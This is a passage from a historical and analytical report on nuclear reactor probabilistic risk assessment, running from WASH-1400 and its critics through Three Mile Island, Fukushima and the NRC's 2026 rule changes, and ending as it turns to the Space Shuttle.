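The old figure of one in a million was therefore about right, or even a little high, for an accident that caused ten early deaths, but far too low for a core melt. Much of the reassurance came from the second half of the calculation, which covered the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. The fault trees had little to do with that half, and there was even less experience to test it against than there was for pumps and valves.

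### The summary and the press release

The Executive Summary was short and partly in question-and-answer form for the general reader. In its best-known comparison, a hundred reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many people in an American population centre. According to the summary, other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. A person living near a plant had a one in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident and one in 2 million for lightning.

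The NRC's press release repeated the figures of 10,000 and one in 5 billion. Hendrie (1979), a later statement by the agency, quotes parts of the release, including the NRC chairman's description of the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". Unlike the AEC, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power.

The comparisons covered only deaths soon after an accident. A footnote to the summary explained that comparable data on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident did not exist. But the summary left the word "early" out of the title of its table, "Average Risk of Fatality by Various Causes". The matching table in the main report is called "Individual Risk of Early Fatality by Various Causes".

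The omission mattered because radiation kills mostly through cancers that appear years later. For an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year. Most would appear over a few decades, so the total would be in the thousands, but the summary never gave it. It printed the yearly number beside the 17,000 cancers the exposed population would normally get in a year, and described the increase as hard to detect.

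For the worst case, CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a page of extracts from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, lists 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. Here too, the summary included the prompt deaths but left out the cancers. The cancer figure was about as high as the worst case in the withheld update of WASH-740, so the new study had mainly attached a very low probability to a disaster of similar scale.

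The summary did contain warnings. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way. The summary also acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, and it left society to decide what risk is acceptable. The comparison for early deaths would hold even if the figure of one in 5 billion were 1,000 times too low, because the true risk would then be one in 5 million, still less than the risk from lightning. But a reader would take this as a comparison of all deaths, and would see a calculated number next to counted ones with little sign of how different the methods were.

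### Objections from inside and outside the agency

The AEC's own regulatory staff had reviewed the draft in 1974, and the AEC (1974) sent their comments to Rasmussen as *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. The staff called the study a significant breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They thought core melts were substantially less frequent than the draft estimated, but they found parts of the consequence calculation too optimistic.

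But the staff also listed many faults to correct. One concerned earthquakes, which the draft had dismissed as a minor cause of core melts. The draft put the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design limit at between 10^-4 and 10^-6 a year. It put the chance that an earthquake at the design limit would disable enough systems to cause a core melt at between 0.1 and 0.01. Multiplying these gives a range from 10^-5 down to 10^-8 a year. The top of that range is about a sixth of the draft's total core melt frequency, and an earthquake beyond the limit would presumably do more damage than one at the limit. The staff called the treatment "too shallow" to support the conclusion that earthquakes were a minor cause.

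They made several further objections:

- The study reported the median of each accident's probability instead of the mean, which made the results about two times too low.
- It stated an uncertainty for the overall risk without showing how it had calculated it.
- It estimated releases of radioactivity only for accidents that began with a large pipe break, although other accidents were more likely to melt the core.
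- It did not establish that Surry and Peach Bottom were typical of 100 reactors. Surry, for example, had an unusual containment building, which operated below atmospheric pressure.
- Its risk to an individual was an average, although the risk depends on how far a person lives from a plant.

The staff also asked for more equations, numbers and computer code, so that readers could follow the work. Other agencies, companies and environmental groups sent about 90 letters. The NRC answered comments in *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final report.

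The best-known outside critics were in the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had been challenging the AEC over emergency cooling. The group's *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and a founder of the group, called the study's numerical conclusions "technically bankrupt" in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion of January 1979. He said the uncertainties were so large that nobody could exclude the possibility that reactors were unsafe. He acknowledged that they might be safe, but complained that the NRC had behaved as if the study could rule out that possibility of danger.

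Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, objected that the study's supporters had cited it to help renew the Price-Anderson Act, the industry's indemnity law. He wrote to the NRC with his concerns, chiefly about the Executive Summary, and in July 1977 the agency appointed a group to review the whole study.

### The Lewis review

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired the group of seven. The NRC deliberately included past critics and defenders of the study. The members included Frank von Hippel of Princeton, a critic, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body. The group reported in September 1978.

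Lewis and colleagues approved of the method. They wrote that it was wrong to call event trees and fault trees fundamentally flawed, because the trees are simply a way of applying logic. They also accepted expert judgement where data were missing, and pointed out that the betting odds on horse races, which are only opinion, match the results remarkably well over time. They objected to how Rasmussen's team had carried out the method, and most seriously to the precision it claimed. The reviewers thought the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, but did not have time to work out a better figure.

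They thought so because data were often scarce and the team had no good way to estimate common-cause failures. Its assumptions in calculating the failure of adjacent control rods were so arbitrary that the reviewers said the result "boggles the mind". The team had also extended the results from two reactors to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between them. One of the two, Peach Bottom, had an automatic pump shut-off that made a core melt after a failed scram ten times less likely, but many other reactors did not have one in 1975.

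The width of the error band greatly affects how often a core melt could be expected. If the true frequency could be five times the estimate, the upper figure is one in 4,000 per reactor-year, or one accident every 40 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. If it could be 50 times the estimate, the same fleet could have one every four years. Operating experience at the time could not rule out the higher rate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but even at a rate of one in 400 per reactor-year, there would have been almost a 50% chance of having none in that time.

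The reviewers could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. It was raised by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident and by often using cautious values from the licensing process. Omitted accidents and common-cause failures lowered it. Some of the mathematical mistakes mattered little. The study fitted almost all its data to log-normal distributions, sometimes badly, but the reviewers doubted that this distorted any result by more than a factor of two or three. After sorting releases of radioactivity by size, the team added to each category 10 per cent of the probability of its neighbours, which overstated the risk. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had made the risk look smaller.

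The reviewers' other main complaints concerned the writing and the treatment of criticism. They could hardly follow a calculation through the report, so outside experts could not check it properly. In some cases the study's staff had ignored or evaded valid comments. The reviewers thought part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality", but they had some sympathy because, they wrote, a "peer comment" in reactor safety could be anything that anybody wrote about anything, and good criticism got lost among the rest. They also concluded that the Executive Summary described the report poorly, understated both the consequences and the uncertainty, and had lent itself to misuse.

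Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC had used the study too little. They said the study had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important, but neither the agency's researchers nor its regulators had changed their priorities enough in response.

Von Hippel added a footnote to the group's approval of the method, doubting that anyone could apply it well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. For 300 reactor-years without a core melt, the 95 per cent upper limit is about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its model supported the difference. Without claiming that the risk was high, von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues over whether better data and more careful work could close that gap. His colleagues did not claim that anyone had shown the risk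 to be low.

The industry thought the study had been too pessimistic. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, EPRI agreed with the Lewis group on most issues, but argued that the results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at most too low by a factor of less than four. Applying these factors to the core melt estimate gives a frequency of roughly one in 5,000 per reactor-year at worst, and most likely around one in 240,000. EPRI was not neutral, and Science Applications, the firm that prepared its comparison, had helped to calculate the study's fault trees and event trees. Even so, EPRI thought the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The study's critics and its supporters in the industry therefore agreed that it had overstated its precision, but disagreed about whether its estimate was too high or too low.

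### What the NRC withdrew

The agency's staff then had trouble agreeing on what the Lewis group had said. NRC (1978), an unofficial transcript of a public meeting of the commissioners on 14 December, records a staff member named Bunch saying that his colleagues seemed to read their own opinions into the review. One commissioner, John Ahearne, took Lewis to mean that the study's numbers were too uncertain even for comparing one accident with another. Most of the staff disagreed, at least in part. They also rejected the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that the study was "discredited". The Union had argued that the NRC's belief in reactor safety depended on the study, so without it the agency would have to reconsider its rules.

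The commissioners decided their position on the study on 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Hendrie, the chairman, sent Congress a policy statement and the instructions to the staff. The table lists the commissioners' decision on each part of the study.

| Part of the study | Decision |
|---|---|
| Executive Summary | The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement". |
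| Peer review | The NRC agreed that it had been inadequate. |
| Overall risk of a reactor accident | The NRC no longer regarded the numerical estimate as reliable. |
| Probabilities of particular events | Staff could use them to compare designs or requirements, after considering the Lewis group's criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision. |
| Model of the consequences | Staff could not base licensing decisions about particular sites on it until someone had refined and tested it. |
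| Probabilistic risk assessment in general | The NRC supported its "extended use" in regulatory decisions. |

The commissioners also told the staff to send the Lewis report and the new statement to all known recipients of the study, and to include both with any further copies. The staff had to find out how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study's estimates. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards now had to mention the wide range of uncertainty.

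The NRC rejected the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figure, but it kept the accident sequences and let its staff use many of the component results. People often say that it rejected the whole study. A few days after the decision, Robert MacNeil opened his programme by announcing that the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report, and Kendall spoke of a repudiation of its central findings. John Taylor, a vice-president of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, replied that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would be using the techniques more effectively. Taylor was right about the techniques, though Kendall was right about the overall risk figure, which was the finding the public had heard most about.

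The opposite simplification is also common. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the agency's history blog, says that the Commission disavowed the Executive Summary. The Commission also disowned the study's central number, which was a much larger concession. Wellock's phrase, "a partial rejection", is more accurate than either simplification.

### Which faults cost the study trust

Apart from the understated uncertainty, the arithmetic errors did the least damage on their own. Several were small, some overstated the risk, and the Lewis group never showed that the total was wrong. If Rasmussen's team had published a much wider uncertainty range, the same calculations would have been harder to attack but less useful to officials who wanted to reassure people.

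The study's presentation did more harm. The Executive Summary particularly troubled Udall, whose letters led to the review, and Lewis and colleagues noted that the public and policymakers read it far more than any other part. At the December meeting, Bunch quoted past NRC correspondence that had called it a fair and accurate explanation, in lay terms, of the full study. Lewis told the Commission that it was not a summary at all and had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, which fits Wellock's account of its origin. The NRC, which had been set up to be impartial, had therefore vouched for public relations material inherited from its predecessor, and readers who discovered this had reason to doubt the technical work as well.

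The handling of critics made the other faults worse, because the NRC had time to correct them. In 1974, when the report was still a draft, AEC staff who agreed with its conclusion questioned its use of medians, its adjustment between release categories, its treatment of earthquakes and its extension to 100 reactors. Four years later the Lewis group found all of these problems in the final version. Mistakes that the team could have fixed or explained in a revision had become evidence that the agency had not listened to its own reviewers.

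Neither Udall nor Kendall accused Rasmussen of dishonesty. Kendall's explanation was that the AEC badly needed a report that reactors were safe, and that such reports sometimes come out the way people want, "consciously or unconsciously". The core melt estimate is evidence against a simple version of this, since it was far higher than the AEC wanted and the team published it anyway. His explanation fits the summary better, because the core melt figure appeared there on the eighth page, after a graph that included meteorites on the second.

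## How reactor accidents changed regulators' use of risk studies

Tom Murley later said the NRC's statement of January 1979 had "a chilling effect on the staff". On 28 March, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half the core of a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. Wellock writes on the NRC's history blog that the accident "saved" the report by Rasmussen's team, because the team had named small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

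### Did the Reactor Safety Study predict Three Mile Island?

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and the reactor scrammed eight seconds later. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but two valves in their lines that should have been open were closed, and no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and opened a relief valve, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped.

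Cooling water escaped through the valve, and injection pumps came on automatically to replace it. But steam forming elsewhere in the system made the operators' main gauge show a rising water level. They had been trained to fear overfilling, so they cut back the injection. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve in the same line, and by then the top of the core was out of the water. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

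The study had covered several of these failures. Its event trees included a relief valve that fails to close again, and it treated valves left shut after maintenance as an important human error. But Rasmussen's team had analysed a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, and the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design. Babcock & Wilcox steam generators held much less water and could boil dry within minutes, so a loss of feedwater raised the pressure quickly. The company had also set the relief valve to open at a lower pressure than the pressure that triggered a scram, so the valve opened during fairly ordinary upsets and had many more chances to stick. After the accident, the NRC had the owners of these plants reverse the two settings. These differences illustrate the objection Harold Lewis's review group had made in 1978, that two reactors could not represent a hundred. The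 study also dealt mainly with operators who failed to do something, and had no systematic way to include operators who misread the situation and turned off a working safety system.

A more specific warning came in September 1977, when the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and the operators also cut back the injection. Nothing melted, because the reactor was at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to tell its customers not to shut off injection in such a case, but his warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

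President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. It found that, by the study's own probabilities, the country should have expected an accident of this kind in its roughly 400 reactor-years of operation. That is fair for the leak. The study put small pipe breaks at about one in 1,000 reactor-years, which gives about a one in three chance of at least one break in 400 reactor-years, even before stuck valves are added. But it put core melts from all causes at one in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives only a one in 50 chance over the same period. The study was right about the class of accident, but it did not identify the sequence of events at this type of plant.

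### The revival after 1979

Kemeny's commission recommended continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, with particular attention to small leaks, multiple failures and human error. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and went further. Rogovin's group blamed the agency's reliance on a short list of design-basis accidents, which had concentrated attention on large pipe breaks. It wanted the NRC to base much more of its design review on quantitative risk analysis. Both inquiries valued PRA mainly as the best available way to find out how serious accidents could happen and what might prevent them, and neither asked the NRC to reinstate the overall risk figure it had just disowned.

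The first big test concerned the Zion plant near Chicago and the Indian Point plant near New York. The Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC in 1979 to shut Indian Point, and the agency's staff considered requiring extra equipment at both plants, such as filtered vents for the containment buildings. The owners hired Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, John Garrick's consulting firm, to carry out full risk assessments, and submitted them in 1981 and 1982. The NRC held special hearings on Indian Point and in 1985 allowed it to keep running.

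The plants' owners used the estimates from these studies to argue that the reactors were no more dangerous than others despite the large populations nearby, and that the extra equipment would bring little benefit. The analysts also examined earthquakes, fires and high winds in much more detail than Rasmussen's team had, and found that such events could contribute as much to the risk as failures inside the plant. The AEC's reviewers had made a similar criticism about earthquakes in 1974.

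By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing PRA as important to licensing reviews, new designs, regulatory requirements and priorities for research and inspection. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Status Report and Guidance for Regulatory Application* (1984) gave the agency's staff draft guidance. The NRC also used risk studies to help resolve old disputes. A 1984 rule on failed scrams required equipment that was independent of the normal shutdown system, which partly addressed E. P. Epler's warning about shared defects. A 1988 rule required each plant to survive a total loss of alternating-current power for a set period, commonly four or eight hours. In both cases risk analysis helped identify an accident that the older rules had neglected, and the NRC addressed it with a deterministic rule.

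### The safety goals

Until August 1986, the NRC had no official answer to Chauncey Starr's question of how safe is safe enough. That month it adopted a policy statement with two numerical health objectives for people living near a plant. For an average person within a mile, the risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

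An American's yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 × 10^-4, and of fatal cancer about 2 × 10^-3. The objectives are one-thousandth of these risks, or 5 × 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-6 a year. The NRC also came to use a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year as a subsidiary objective, because core damage frequency is much easier to estimate than deaths.

Like the Executive Summary of 1975, the policy compares nuclear risk with everyday risks, but it sets a goal and leaves open whether any plant meets it. The commissioners intended the objectives as a guide to whether the rules as a whole were strict enough, not as a condition for licensing individual plants. The objectives count only deaths, so an accident that killed nobody but forced a whole city to evacuate would barely affect the calculated risk.

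### Five plants and then all of them

The NRC repeated Rasmussen's work with newer methods to find out how existing reactors compared with the goals. It published a first draft of the study, NUREG-1150, in 1987. The draft relied on expert judgement for many questions about how a molten core would behave and whether the containment would hold, because nobody had enough data. Review panels objected that too few experts had taken part, that many came from the laboratories doing the work, and that the report did not explain the experts' reasoning well enough for outsiders to check it. The last complaint was close to one the Lewis group had made nine years earlier.

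This time the agency redid the work. For the second draft, in 1989, analysts recruited larger panels that included outside experts, trained the panelists to estimate probabilities, had them exchange evidence and recorded the basis for each answer. Another panel, led by Herbert Kouts, reviewed the draft before the final version appeared in December 1990. That version covered Surry and Peach Bottom again, as well as Zion, Sequoyah and Grand Gulf, and reported means and medians with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

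All five plants met the health objectives. At Surry, the mean risk of early death was about 2 × 10^-8 a year, 1/25 of the objective, and the cancer risk was about 2 × 10^-9, 1/1,000 of the objective. Peach Bottom's risk of early death was 5 × 10^-11. A figure that small is open to the objection, made by Toby Ord and colleagues, that the analysis is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen.

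The earthquake analysis gives a better idea of how much the totals could be trusted. Two groups of experts, one working for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other for EPRI, had separately estimated how often strong earthquakes would strike sites in the eastern United States. The NRC's analysts ran their model with both sets of estimates.

| Mean core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Surry | Peach Bottom |
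|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 4 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-6 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore estimates | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 7.7 × 10^-5 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI estimates | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 3.1 × 10^-6 |

The choice of experts changed the earthquake risk by a factor of about five at Surry and 25 at Peach Bottom. At Surry, the combined frequency of core damage from internal failures and earthquakes was 6.5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year with the EPRI figures, which met the objective of 10^-4, and 1.6 × 10^-4 with the Livermore figures, which did not. The NRC published both results, a considerable improvement on stating a single uncertainty factor of five for everything.

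In 1988, the NRC asked every plant owner to search its reactors for weaknesses, and in 1991 it extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other external events. Owners used PRA for internal failures but could use simpler methods for external events. These examinations led owners to propose more than 500 improvements. The estimated core damage frequencies varied widely, partly because the plants differed and partly because the analysts made different assumptions, so they were a poor basis for ranking different owners' plants.

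### How much extra risk is acceptable?

In 1995 the commissioners adopted a general policy that staff should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement deterministic rules and support defence in depth. Staff could also use it to remove requirements that cost a lot and did little for safety. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" regulation and describes it as combining quantitative probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement. Under "risk-based" regulation, decisions would rest on the estimate alone.

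Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, turned this policy into a procedure for owners who want to change something about a licensed plant, such as how long a pump may be out for repair. The NRC looks mainly at how much the change would increase core damage frequency.

| Increase per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^-6 | Considers the change, unless the plant's total appears to be well above 10^-4 |
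| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers the change if the owner can show that the total is below 10^-4 |
| More than 10^-5 | Does not normally consider the change |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The owner must also show that the change complies with the regulations (or request an exemption), preserves defence in depth and leaves adequate safety margins. The owner must then monitor the results.

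Suppose the owner of the invented reactor wants to take one of its two emergency pumps out of service for a month every year. During that month the reactor depends on a single pump, so the probability of losing emergency cooling is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. With normal cooling lost 0.01 times a year, the increase in core damage frequency is:

0.01 × 1/12 × (0.01 − 0.0001) = 8 × 10^-6 a year

This is in the middle band, so the NRC would consider the request. If the outage lasted one day a year, the increase would be about 3 × 10^-7, which is in the lowest band.

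An increase is in one respect easier to estimate than a total. If the analyst overlooks an accident that has nothing to do with the pumps and would occur 10^-5 times a year, the totals before and after the change are both too low by that amount, so the difference between them is unaffected. An error about the pumps themselves still matters. If each one actually fails on two demands in 100, the increase is 1.6 × 10^-5, and the owner should not normally get permission. The middle band also depends on the plant's total core damage frequency, the kind of figure the NRC had called unreliable in 1979.

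The NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001 tested this approach. Inspectors at other plants had found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse asked for more time, and the NRC's staff, relying partly on a risk estimate, let the reactor run until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The risk estimate had covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the lid, so comparing it with the thresholds could not account for a danger that was directly relevant to the decision. Congressional auditors later criticised the NRC for documenting its decision poorly and neglecting the uncertainty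 in the estimate.

### Peer review as a requirement

Lewis and colleagues had complained that outsiders could not follow the 1975 calculations and that the study's staff had dismissed valid comments. These faults persisted for years. Analysts at EG&G Idaho, a contractor, reviewed a PRA that Pickard, Lowe and Garrick had done for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In their review, on file at the NRC, they wrote that they had trouble even finding the assumptions, which were scattered through the report and often unstated.

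Engineering societies developed a standard for PRAs, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published in 2002. It sets out what an acceptable PRA must contain, from the choice of initiating events to the treatment of common-cause failures, and requires analysts to document their assumptions and sources of uncertainty. A team that did not work on the PRA then checks it against the standard and reports its findings. An owner who wants to use the PRA in an application must resolve the findings or explain why they do not affect the request. The NRC accepts these reviews, with some conditions, so its staff can concentrate on the parts of the PRA that matter to a decision.

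An unresolved finding can now hold up an application, which directly addresses the complaint that criticism was ignored. This does less to satisfy the public, because the reviewers mostly come from other nuclear companies and consultancies, and owners do not usually publish the full models. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to this secrecy in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), and to the common assumption that a plant has no undiscovered design errors. Peer reviewers can use a standard to check whether analysts followed accepted practice, but they may well approve a study that leaves something out if accepted practice leaves it out too.

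### What the assessments for Fukushima left out

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water left only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators able to supply power and disabled much of the switchgear and some of the batteries. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

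The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed against tsunamis deterministically, choosing a maximum height from historical records and later calculations. By 2009 that height was about 6 metres. TEPCO's PRAs dealt mainly with failures inside the plant and did not include a full analysis of core damage from a tsunami. They also treated each reactor separately, although one tsunami could hit them all. Multiplying the failure rates of the 13 diesel generators would have given a negligible probability of losing 12 at once, but a single wave disabled that many.

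In 2008, three years before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, using a government research body's assumptions about offshore earthquakes. Managers asked for further study and did not build higher defences. In December 1999, a storm had flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled safety equipment. A PRA for tsunamis at Fukushima would have relied on a very uncertain estimate of how often such waves occur, but it could have shown that any wave that rose a few metres above the plant's ground level would disable nearly all the emergency power.

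Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The new regulator required plants, including existing ones, to defend against larger tsunamis and prepare for severe accidents. In the United States, the NRC ordered plant owners in March 2012 to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel after a prolonged loss of power from any cause. This order, the origin of FLEX, did not depend on an estimate of how often such a disaster would happen.

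The NRC also told owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards. At most American sites, the new estimate for at least one kind of flood was higher than the one used in the design. The NRC's staff proposed a rule that would have required owners to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement and deal with plants case by case.

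Risk estimates had more influence on the NRC's decision about filtered vents. After Fukushima, the agency's staff recommended them for reactors with containment buildings similar to those that had failed. The filters would trap much of the radioactive material when operators released steam to relieve pressure. The staff admitted that the calculated benefits did not justify the cost, because core damage was so improbable, but argued for filters as defence in depth. The commissioners required stronger vents in 2013 and decided in 2015 not to pursue a rule on filters. They also considered other arguments, but the low probability of core damage was the main reason the filters appeared to be poor value.

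Fukushima also exposed the gap in the safety goals. Radiation from the accident killed few people, if any, but more than 150,000 left their homes, so the individual risk of death alone greatly understates how serious the accident was.

### Is each accident an exception?

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that nuclear institutions have ways of explaining an accident that protect the credibility of their risk assessments. He identifies four:

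- The assessment did not really fail, because the event was beyond what the plant was designed to withstand.
- The assessment failed, but it was unlike those made elsewhere, for example because Japan's regulators were too close to the industry.
- The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules on which it depended.
- The assessment was flawed, but experts have since corrected the flaw.

Downer accepts that these explanations are sometimes true. TEPCO did have a weak regulator, and engineers did learn from the accident. He objects that the explanations let people treat every accident as irrelevant to the next assessment. If people always blame one country, one company or an earlier version of the method, no accident can count against the method itself. More fundamentally, he argues that analysts can't directly test a claim of extreme reliability, so they have to judge whether the model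 is complete and whether its assumptions will hold. An accident is evidence of how good those judgements are, and other plants' assessments depend on similar ones.

The American flood studies support Downer on the second explanation. The NRC's review found understated flood hazards at most American sites, which suggests that the failing was not peculiar to Japan. American plants did not necessarily face a comparable danger, since many of the recalculated floods were only a little higher or would have done no serious damage, but the assessments in both countries shared a weakness. Three Mile Island fits Downer's argument less well, because that accident did lead regulators to change their methods, and in the direction that the earlier risk study had suggested.

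George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who later served as an NRC commissioner, published a practitioner's defence of the method seven years before Fukushima, in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He acknowledged that the assessments handled some things badly, including human behaviour during accidents, software, safety culture, and errors in design and manufacture. But he argued that they let analysts examine thousands of accident sequences with multiple failures, many of which the traditional rules would miss. He also argued that they gave engineers from different fields a shared understanding of the plant and opened the uncertainties to discussion. He thought it was unfair to judge the method as if regulators based decisions on it alone, since they used the results together with defence in depth and other requirements.

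On this view, Fukushima is a reason to do more PRA, because a wider assessment would have included the tsunami. Downer would recognise this as his fourth explanation. The argument is more than an excuse, since the fault can be stated precisely and others can check for it, but it cannot reassure anyone about omissions that nobody has yet identified.

Apostolakis and Downer are partly answering different questions. Apostolakis defends using PRA to find weaknesses and compare options, while Downer attacks confidence in the overall accident probability it produces. Their positions conflict when a regulator uses a low overall probability to decide that further protection is unnecessary, as with the filtered vents. The defence that PRA is only one input among several is weakest there, because the calculated value of every possible improvement depends directly on that probability.

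### The American rules in late 2026

Most of these instruments were designed for large reactors cooled by ordinary water that had decades of operating records. Companies now want to license reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, and many of the old rules make little sense for these designs. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a framework for them. The NRC describes the resulting regulations, known as Part 53, as risk-informed and "technology-inclusive".

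The NRC's commissioners approved the new licensing framework for advanced reactors on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The framework is optional, and the two older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

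PRA largely complements the prescriptive rules under the older licensing routes, but according to K&L Gates it becomes central under Part 53 to emergency planning, security planning and safety classification, which determines how strictly the NRC regulates each piece of equipment. The assessment should cover external hazards, accidents that affect several reactor modules at once and the risks of unfamiliar fuels and coolants. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets and must justify them. One available method, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, plots each accident sequence's frequency and radiation dose against a target line, much as F. R. Farmer suggested in 1967.

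This gives PRA its largest formal role so far, for the reactors with the least data. An analyst can use existing failure rates for ordinary pumps and valves, but has few records of how a new fuel or coolant behaves over decades. An earlier draft of Part 53 included a second route that relied less on PRA, partly because some companies considered a full assessment too burdensome. The commissioners removed that route in 2024.

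A wider overhaul has been under way since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, speed up licensing, and reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation raise cancer risk. That assumption changed the cancer estimate in the NRC's two-reactor study more than a hundredfold, so revising it could make every reactor appear much safer without any change to the plants.

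On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page package of 17 changes, including more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

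For very small reactors, the agency has proposed another licensing route, Part 57, which so far keeps a deterministic limit. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, about three years' worth of natural background radiation. The applicant could analyse either a deliberately extreme accident or a "maximum credible" one, which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. The second option again requires deciding which accidents are credible.

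The reactor could also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The NRC calls this additional defence in depth, because a small reactor has less material to release even if the accident analysis has missed something. But it has asked whether to replace the fuel limit with a performance-based criterion. That would give designers more freedom but make the protection depend more on the analysis being right.

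The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the executive order in October 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports. The rule lets companies support commercial applications with analyses and test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and Defense. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that this would weaken independent civilian oversight. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* adds that commenters worried about differences between military and civilian risk thresholds. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and hold applicants to all its existing requirements.

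Whether the agency can do so depends partly on its staff. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time posts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had already left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Under Part 53, the NRC's reviewers have to judge whether an applicant has chosen suitable risk measures and whether the model leaves out anything important, which takes more experience than checking compliance with a prescriptive rule.

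## Disputed estimates for the Space Shuttle and pathogen laboratories

NASA, like the AEC, had an early risk estimate that it did not want the public to see. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones reports that a calculation during the Apollo programme put the chance of a successful Moon mission at less than 5 per cent. NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. The details are uncertain, and NASA's own guide to PRA introduces the story with "Legend has it".

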